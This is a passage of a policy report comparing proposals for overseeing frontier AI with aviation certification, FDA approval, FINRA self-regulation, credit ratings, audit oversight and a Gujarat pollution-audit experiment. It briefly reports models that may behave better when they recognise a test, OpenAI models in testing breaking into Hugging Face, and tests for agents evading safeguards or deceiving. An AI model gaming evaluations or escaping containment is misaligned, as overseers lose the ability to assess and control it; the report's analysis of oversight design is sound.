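An agency can also reduce the harm from a false alarm by treating a flag as a reason for a closer look. Similarly, when the FDA turns down an application, it tells the company what is wrong, and the company can apply again.

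### How Boeing's staff checked Boeing's aircraft

Before an airliner goes on sale in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must give its design a type certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply and how the company will show that the aircraft meets each one. The company bends the wings under one and a half times the greatest load it expects in service and shows that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. FAA pilots may also fly the aircraft. Each aircraft built needs its own certificate, and if a fault appears later, the FAA can order every owner to repair it.

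The FAA has never had enough engineers to check all this itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. It used to appoint them individually, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they answered to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

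The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. At first, MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds, based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA had left the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's staff. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

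The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but the FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

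Delegation was only part of the problem. FAA engineers knew about the early version of MCAS and considered it low-risk, but the design later changed, and the people who understood the change worked for Boeing. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the delegated staff who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Congress has since required the FAA to approve each member of the delegated staff.

An AI agency would be tempted to delegate for the same reason. Hatheway points out that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Models also change more often than aircraft, so an agency would need a clear rule about which changes reopen an approval.

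### From an FDA for algorithms to the June proposals

In "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 article in the *Administrative Law Review*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that courts would struggle to deal with harm from software whose behaviour even its makers couldn't predict or explain. He proposed a federal agency that would set standards for algorithms and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective.

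Carpenter, an expert on the FDA's history, doubted that its approval process would suit frontier AI models. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell gave several reasons. The product is hard to define, because other companies adapt a model and build it into their own services. Nobody can list the possible harms or estimate their likelihood the way a drug company roughly can for a drug. Harm can also spread from one user to people who never used the product. They thought that better tests, and experience with lighter rules, might make approval more practical later.

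President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that does not require AI models to be approved before release. He had planned to sign an earlier draft twelve days before, but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand after calls from David Sacks and other industry figures, according to Lawfare. The earlier draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

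The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). De Mooy accepts that a security review is reasonable but wants published thresholds, a time limit, written reasons and an appeal (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). She points out that export rules have long stated the encryption strength at which controls apply, while the government has kept its methods of assessment secret. Doing the same for AI would let a developer know in advance whether its model needs a review.

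Critics with quite different politics have concluded that the scheme is, in effect, licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary" regime, and the Center for American Progress considered it voluntary in name only. They have a good case, given the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic the same month.

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The evaluators could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would publish their findings and its response. If the evaluators missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without waiting for them.

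Congress dropped a similar rule for drugs in 1962. That rule was stricter, because it let the FDA refuse a drug within 60 days. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan of the same title, notes that the requirement is only as strong as the evaluators' capacity to keep up. With $10 million a year, they may often run out of time. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress does this before the federal evaluators have working tests, there will be a period with neither state laws on frontier safety nor working federal tests.

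Eight days later Amodei went further, proposing that outside testers examine models trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst, said the plan had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) partly meets that objection by exempting developers with under $500 million in yearly AI revenue, unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic and its largest rivals would all have to comply.

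The framework is also milder than the essay. It lists blocking as one of several options and suggests limits, such as requiring the agency to sue for a court order or to act only on listed violations. Developers would publish test results when they release a model and a risk report every six months. The agency could then fine them, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. None of this requires approval before release. The United States regulates cars in roughly this way, with makers certifying their own cars and the government testing some and ordering recalls. Amodei lists cars, aircraft and drugs together, but only aircraft and drugs need prior approval.

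Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Yet the August framework exempts open models, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relies on a leak to Axios.

### What would count as proof

A drug trial has an endpoint, the outcome researchers agree beforehand to count, such as heart attacks within a year. If the true endpoint takes too long to observe, they may use a surrogate, a measurement they expect to predict it. Surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a large trial that later measured deaths, 7.7% of patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 3% of those given a placebo.

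Most AI tests use surrogate endpoints. A high score on a set of hacking exercises suggests that a model could break into a company, but the exercises usually leave out the staff who might notice the attack. A better endpoint would be whether the model can complete a whole attack on a realistic copy of a hospital network with its defences switched on. For biological weapons, researchers could randomly give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills. To test safeguards, they could measure how long skilled testers take to get past them. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control, so an agency that had to certify a model safe in that respect would be guessing.

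Testing AI models raises two further difficulties that have no close parallel in medicine. First, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas a tumour behaves the same in or out of a trial. If that halved the catch rate in the invented example from 80% to 40%, the test would miss 1.2 of the 2 dangerous models and still hold back 9.8 safe ones. Second, a developer can give a model new tools or a little extra training in an afternoon, whereas a pill stays as the FDA approved it. OpenAI's plan calls for thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but leaves others to set them. A sensible threshold would depend on what changed, so that connecting a model to a bank's payment system would require another evaluation but giving it a friendlier tone would not.

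Releasing a model in stages could provide some of the evidence that a phase 3 trial provides for a drug. The government might test the model first, then a few hundred organisations, then the public, much as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. But for a staged release to be as informative as a trial, somebody would have to decide in advance what to look for in the second stage and what result would stop the third.

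Amodei wants drug regulators to speed up. A typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through the system, and he fears that AI will produce more candidates than the system can handle. He suggests accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests and developing more surrogate endpoints for slow diseases. Wanting lighter rules for drugs is consistent with wanting stricter ones for AI, because regulators have long experience with drugs. But the heart drugs of the 1980s are a reason to check that a new surrogate endpoint predicts deaths before relying on it.

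### Models at work before release

Merck had to satisfy the FDA before the first volunteer took Vioxx, four years before it applied to sell the drug. Aircraft makers likewise need a special certificate before test flights, which must take place over open water or thinly populated areas. Most of the AI proposals would require approval before release but not permission before testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a rule about release would not have applied to them.

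The executive order has the same gap, since its 30 days count back from the first release to outside partners. The Blaze reports that the leaked framework also requires companies to limit their own employees' use of a model during the review. That would help a little, but employees may have been using the model for weeks before the review starts.

OpenAI's plan would have outside assessors periodically examine powerful models used inside the company, but its duty to report serious incidents covers only "deployed models". Under Anthropic's framework, six-monthly risk reports would include any internal model much riskier than those on sale, but the framework doesn't specify whether the agency could stop a developer from using such a model. It also makes loss of control reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Both proposals predate the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, and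 it isn't clear that either company would have had to report it under its own definition.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would close most of this gap by treating internal use as deployment. Senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a better design than June's export-control letter because the government would have to persuade a judge. ARI would also have government examiners check each developer continuously, so that officials learn of an emergency in time to issue an order.

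The developers' promises are voluntary for now. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A compulsory version couldn't simply copy the FDA's 30-day wait, because developers constantly make new versions of a model and start using them immediately. An agency could instead approve the test environment, including what the agents in it can access and who watches them, and let the developer run any model there within those terms. The developer would need new permission to connect the agents to the internet or to let many more of them work together. Boeing made a similar change when it raised the limit on MCAS from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

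## Industry-funded regulators: the financial model for AI

Boeing's employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf while reporting to Boeing managers. American stockbrokers also police themselves, but their inspectors work for a separate private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In the summer of 2026, some leading AI executives and several of President Trump's senior officials wanted to regulate frontier developers the way FINRA regulates brokers. The officials got as far as drafting an executive order before other executives took their objections to Trump.

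### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares, bonds and other investments for their customers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that regulates an industry, is funded by that industry and works under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing as other industries that Congress has put under bodies of this kind.

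Membership is compulsory, and most brokerage firms could not stay in business outside FINRA.

Suppose a broker puts most of a retired teacher's savings into a risky oil venture because it pays him a large commission. A FINRA examiner reviews the firm's records, notices the sale and asks the firm to justify it. If the firm has no good answer, FINRA can fine it or, for serious misconduct, expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's rules have the force of law, so the firm can't just refuse to pay.

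FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can't have a significant business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must work for one or have done so recently. If two public governors regularly side with the industry, the industry has a majority of 12 to 10.

The SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete them, and can act against brokers itself. It seldom changes the rules, but Thomas thinks this kind of threat is essential. Without it, an industry body's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop.

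### The government moves in

The SEC once had less control. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, according to the libertarian Cato Institute. As SEC chair, William O. Douglas said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The Maloney Act extended the arrangement to trading outside the exchanges and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private bodies' rules and penalties, write rules of its own and enforce the law directly.

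Courts have pushed in the same direction. When FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, the firm sued. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion can put a firm out of business, and Congress generally can't give a private body that power unless a public official has the final say.

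An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face the same problem. Supporters want a private body because it can move faster than a government agency, but the more power it has, the more government review the courts will require. If a developer needs approval before release, the model waits during an appeal, and the delay mostly hurts the developer. But if the body wants to withdraw a model already in use, the public remains exposed to its risks until the appeal ends. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for review and a law specifying whether a model may operate with temporary safeguards during the review.

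FINRA has critics on the right and the left. In 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing it and similar bodies, calling them an opaque and unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), in the same outlet, argued that such a body might still be the best option for AI because federal rule-making is too slow. From the left, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts self-regulation only as one part of AI oversight.

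### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, the month after Google proposed a FINRA-style body. He argues that commercial and international competition is pushing AI forward faster than anyone can understand it. He wants the United States to set up a standards body under federal supervision, with a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire first-rate researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

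California's law identifies frontier models by the computing used to train them. Hassabis would use their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The body would choose the benchmarks, set the qualifying scores and update them regularly. Scores are closer than computing to what people worry about, and they would catch a capable model trained with little computing. But a developer might not know before training whether its model would qualify, and could deliberately make it score badly.

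If the body raises the scores as AI improves, a model that needed a review in 2026 could go on sale without one in 2028, even though its ability to break into computers would be the same. That would be acceptable only if hospitals and other likely targets had fixed the relevant flaws by then. A separate, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but it would bring more small developers under the rules every year.

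Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test models for hacking skill, help with biological weapons and other serious dangers. It would also check whether models acting as agents try to get round their safeguards or show signs of deception. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months to begin with. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

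Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. A board that preferred voluntary rules could keep finding them inadequate, and given the present state of testing it would often be right. Congress could prevent indefinite delay by setting a date for compulsory review in advance.

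If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. A slowdown that bound only the developers at the frontier would let those just behind catch up, while one that bound everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage.

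Hassabis published his essay the day after OpenAI's models finished breaking into Hugging Face, and two days before Hugging Face announced it. His proposal deals mainly with model release, so it might not have prevented the break-in. Thomas, writing at the end of July, would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff would use them. He would also have inspectors audit how developers choose training data, train models and monitor them afterwards.

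### The Treasury plan

On 17 July, Bloomberg reporters Eastland and Cook revealed that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. It would create an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was meant to reassure Wall Street firms worried about AI hacking and AI companies tired of unpredictable government interventions, such as the June order that cut off Anthropic's models.

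Nobody would say publicly how the regulator would test models, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor in some ways. Thomas points out that it has more experience supervising self-regulatory bodies than any other agency, but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, the federal testing centre, which he would separate from the standards institute that houses it.

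In August officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The plan had stalled by the end of the month, as Hess (2026) also noted in *US still pinning down AI approach*. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this to Trump's conversations with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Elon Musk. All three were concerned about who would sit on the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July. Trump did not agree to set up the body.

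An order could not have created a true equivalent of FINRA anyway. Thomas thinks only legislation could make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Without it, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the agreed standards. That would give developers a reason to join, but a company with enough private customers could still stay out.

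Trump chose a looser arrangement in September, when six companies signed his voluntary accord. Each is to hire its own external auditor instead of sharing an inspector. According to CNA, the companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and each aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

In October Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Its head, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, so he has led the agency that supervises FINRA. But his public comments have focused on incident reporting, and he has said the task force is considering whether to make it compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. By early December the administration had not publicly revived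 the FINRA plan, and the task force's recommendations were due at the start of February.

### Five questions about the design

Shortly after Bloomberg's report, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, in which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy discuss what a FINRA for AI would need. One of the three policy specialists had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and another the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They think the basic model could work but find five questions unresolved.

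An inspector who depends on a company's money may hesitate to fail its product, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A public majority on the board helps protect independence, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities gradually change.

**National security.** Unlike an examination of a brokerage firm, an examination of a frontier model might reveal military secrets, such as a new way to disable a power grid. A body with early access to every such model would therefore be a prime target for spies. The public would learn little about its work if intelligence agencies ran it, but keeping them out might leave dangerous abilities unexamined. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearance brief the test designers on current threats but not write the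 tests itself. The public would see overall ratings, each developer would see its own confidential results, and only cleared officials would see the most dangerous details.

**Legitimacy.** Other governments may not trust a body that American companies pay for, and the American public may not trust it if it ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, but that could conflict with the need for secrecy. Thomas would exclude foreign developers from membership, partly because foreign nationals can't get the necessary clearances. Allied governments could perhaps help set standards without seeing classified results. Adding jobs and inequality to the tests would be harder, since nobody can measure a model's effect on employment in the 30 days before its release.

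**Access and talent.** Developers currently decide for each release whether outside testers may see a model and on what terms. Nguyen and colleagues want each developer to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. Testers are also scarce. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI's entire annual budget of $10 million would pay for about ten engineers and leave nothing for computers.

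**Measurement.** Testers still disagree about how to assess frontier models, and a result may no longer hold after the developer changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's methods and keep monitoring them, instead of certifying a model once. They would also have the body admit that its early findings are provisional. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with Hassabis's plan to make each model pass a test. A body that calls its results provisional will struggle to persuade a judge that they justify blocking a product worth billions of dollars.

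Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to separate three jobs. One organisation would define what counts as safe and properly tested, using no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, so that evaluators could compare their results. Independent institutions would do the testing. The paper suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

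The separation addresses a real problem, since a company that funds the people defining "safe" can influence every later test. But Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source for the neutral money, and Congress has provided very little. Thomas instead proposes a levy on the companies that supply computing power, who would pass the charge on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum. Some of the money would still come from AI developers, but none of them could threaten to withhold it. This is probably the more practical solution for a body that needs expensive staff quickly.

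The Cato Institute would divide oversight by type of risk. A private body for hacking risks would answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks would answer to the health department. Each supervisor would already understand its field, and a mistake in one body's tests need not affect the other's. But developers might try to have their models tested by whichever body was more lenient. There is also no obvious supervisor for loss of control, because no existing department specialises in machines that evade their operators. The Cato Institute would leave questions that cross these boundaries to CAISI, which would also set minimum standards for every body.

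### What FINRA has that an AI body would lack

FINRA has thousands of member firms as well as a statute, whereas an AI body might have only five or six members. FINRA's board has more seats for industry governors than Trump's accord had signatories, and one of those signatories, Nvidia, is mainly a chip company. If six developers paid equal shares of an AI body's budget, each would provide about 17% of it, so a threat to stop paying would be serious. This is another argument for Thomas's levy.

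Having so few members also makes punishment harder. If FINRA expels a small brokerage firm, its customers can take their money elsewhere. If an AI body suspended one of the largest developers, hospitals, banks and government departments might lose software they used every day. The body would need penalties mild enough to use. Thomas suggests requiring extra tests for a borderline model and monitoring repeat offenders more closely, while leaving suspensions and large fines to the government supervisor.

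Having so few developers could help inspectors get to know each one well. Thomas also expects developers to want their rivals inspected, since a strict rule usually costs some companies more than others. He may be right, but six developers can also learn to go easy on each other, especially as they have less to fear from a rival's accident than nuclear plant owners did.

Third, FINRA has a large body of settled rules. A broker who forges a customer's signature has broken one, and an examiner can prove it by comparing documents. There is no equally clear rule about how much hacking ability is too much in an AI model. FINRA's examiners mostly check whether firms follow rules, while an AI body's staff would have to work out what many of the rules should be.

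An AI body could start with duties that are already fairly clear. An examiner can check whether a developer guards its weights, reports accidents on time and blocks its test computers from the internet. Thomas proposes that a safety officer at each developer sign off on its tests, possibly under a licence that the body could take away. These officers would also form a committee that could report new dangers directly to the board. A warning like those OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in could then reach people outside the company.

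### Would it protect the companies already ahead?

Vice President JD Vance found it strange that so many frontier developers were asking for regulation and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk made a similar complaint about the industry-funded body. The three men have their own interests, since stricter rules could slow their businesses too, but they could still be right. Steele, who wants more regulation than they do, also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors.

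Hassabis's proposal partly addresses the charge by exempting models below the frontier, so a start-up selling a modest chatbot would have no obligations to the body. Any organisation could join the frontier group by building a good enough model. But a start-up that reached the threshold would have to pass tests that its largest competitors had helped to design. A 30-day review would also be harder on a start-up than on Google, which could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. A start-up with a single product might earn nothing from it for a month and would still have to pay its staff.

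Who sets the threshold matters because established developers might want it low enough to burden a new rival, or defined to exempt some of their own products. Hassabis would let the standards body set it. Thomas would give the decision to the government supervisor, because the threshold determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules. He would also have developers elect the industry's board members instead of giving each company a permanent seat. A new independent member would need the support of both the industry members and the existing independent ones. This would prevent the industry from filling the board with its allies, but also let it reject a critic.

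Open-weight models are a harder case. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the supervisor's rules but have no part in the self-regulatory body. The supervisor could test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Companies could deploy only registered models, and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This would spare small firms the cost of testing and give them clear grounds to complain if the developers of closed models wrote rules that open models could rarely meet.

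*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier argument for a FINRA-style body, replies that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying. A formal body would at least give outsiders a recognised role. The fate of the Treasury plan supports that reply, because three executives helped to stop the plan by talking privately with the president. But a company with a seat on the board could still lobby him privately.

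The best protection against favouritism is for the government to keep the final decision. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for compulsory standards that the government has the authority to set and enforce. Anthropic's draft bill of October would let the government block a model with a judge's approval, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. An industry-funded body could still do the testing under either approach. A start-up that thought the tests were rigged could then take its case to someone who didn't compete with it.

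## Outside auditors: who hires, pays and checks them

FINRA inspects every brokerage firm, and a firm that dislikes its inspector can't hire a different one. The AI safety law that Illinois passed in 2026 requires each large frontier developer to hire a third-party auditor (an outside firm or institute that checks a developer's systems or claims), but lets the developer choose which one. The companies that signed the White House accord also promised to hire their own auditors. An auditor hired this way can lose a customer by finding a serious problem.

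### Ratings that the seller paid for

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors bought ratings from agencies such as Moody's. The agencies then began charging the borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating without paying for it.

The conflict of interest was tolerable for ordinary company bonds, because thousands of companies needed ratings and no single one mattered much to an agency's income. It was more serious for mortgage securities, which banks created by pooling thousands of home loans and selling investors a claim on the repayments. A few banks put together most of these pools and paid high fees for ratings, and a bank could show the same pool to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis,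 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The parallel is closer still because the agencies had only a small number of banks as customers, and an AI auditor would have even fewer clients.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign each new mortgage security to a credit rating agency, so that banks could no longer choose who rated their securities. Congress turned the plan into a study before passing the final law, and the SEC never introduced the system. Sellers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

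### Enron's auditor and the board that came after

In 2000 Enron, an energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships it controlled. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of the methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

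Enron paid Andersen $52 million, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The firm could have afforded to lose that money, but its Houston partners could not, because Enron was their biggest client. An AI auditor with four clients would depend on each for about a quarter of its income.

At the time, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work, much as nuclear plant owners do. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report, which came out the month after Enron's bankruptcy.

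Congress replaced these reviews in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body that inspects the auditors of companies listed on the stock market. The SEC appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be accountants. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory levy, so the auditors can't threaten its budget. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. For a selection of each firm's audits, they check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

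The same law stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays.

After two decades of inspections, the board's inspectors still found serious gaps in the evidence for 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, and a gap in the evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. KPMG hired people from the board who passed it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and its staff tidied up the files in advance. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case.

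In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill. That July, the SEC's chairman asked the head of the board to resign. The board's budget fell by about 9% for 2026, and in January of that year the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members.

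### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

Scandals show that auditors sometimes give in to the companies that pay them, but not how common this is or whether different terms would prevent it. The best evidence on both points comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where a court ordered in 1996 that the most polluting plants have an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator.

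Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years. The other half carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
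- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to a random 20% of the readings and measured the same chimney or drain again. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants under the old system, so they could check those auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

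Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the terms of the work rather than from picking more honest auditors. The plants' pollution also fell by about 28% compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state.

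The experiment made several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Back-checks alone are a considerable deterrent to an auditor who cheats often. If engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, an auditor who invents one reading has an 80% chance of escaping a check. If he invents ten, the chance that engineers check none of them is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, because AI evaluators need an income as much as pollution auditors do. The back-checks are harder to copy. Two honest engineers measuring the same pollution will get roughly the same reading, but two honest teams testing a model for deception may reach different conclusions, with no instrument to show which is right. A second team could still usefully repeat simpler checks, such as whether a test computer can reach the internet or whether a known jailbreak still works.

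Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had plenty because measuring smoke is routine work. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and their skills differ, but even a random choice between two would stop a developer from picking the more lenient one. Honest reports led to cleaner plants in Gujarat because a regulator could punish the offenders, so an honest report on a dangerous model will achieve less if nobody has the power to act on it.

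### Private regulators in competition

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the goals and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would write the detailed rules and check compliance, competing on quality and price. One might find a way to test containment in a day while its rivals took a month. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that let its clients fall short of the goals.

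The Foundation for American Innovation favors the idea of private regulators and expects them to attract engineers who have left AI companies, people from the insurance industry and staff from government safety institutes. It also expects each regulator to build a track record.

The danger is that developers will shop for the easiest regulator, as the banks shopped for ratings. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice. That should work for products like self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes every month and compare one regulator's clients with another's, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a lax regulator has four clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. There is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that nothing will have happened after five years. If so, the regulator's record will look as good as a strict regulator's. Officials would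 have to judge its methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the private market was supposed to supply.

### What the state laws require

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety duties on large AI developers and the first to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July. Its audit rule applies from January 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

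The developer picks and pays the auditor. It is not allowed to make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year if it dislikes the report. The act does not mention consulting, which brought Andersen more money from Enron than the audit did.

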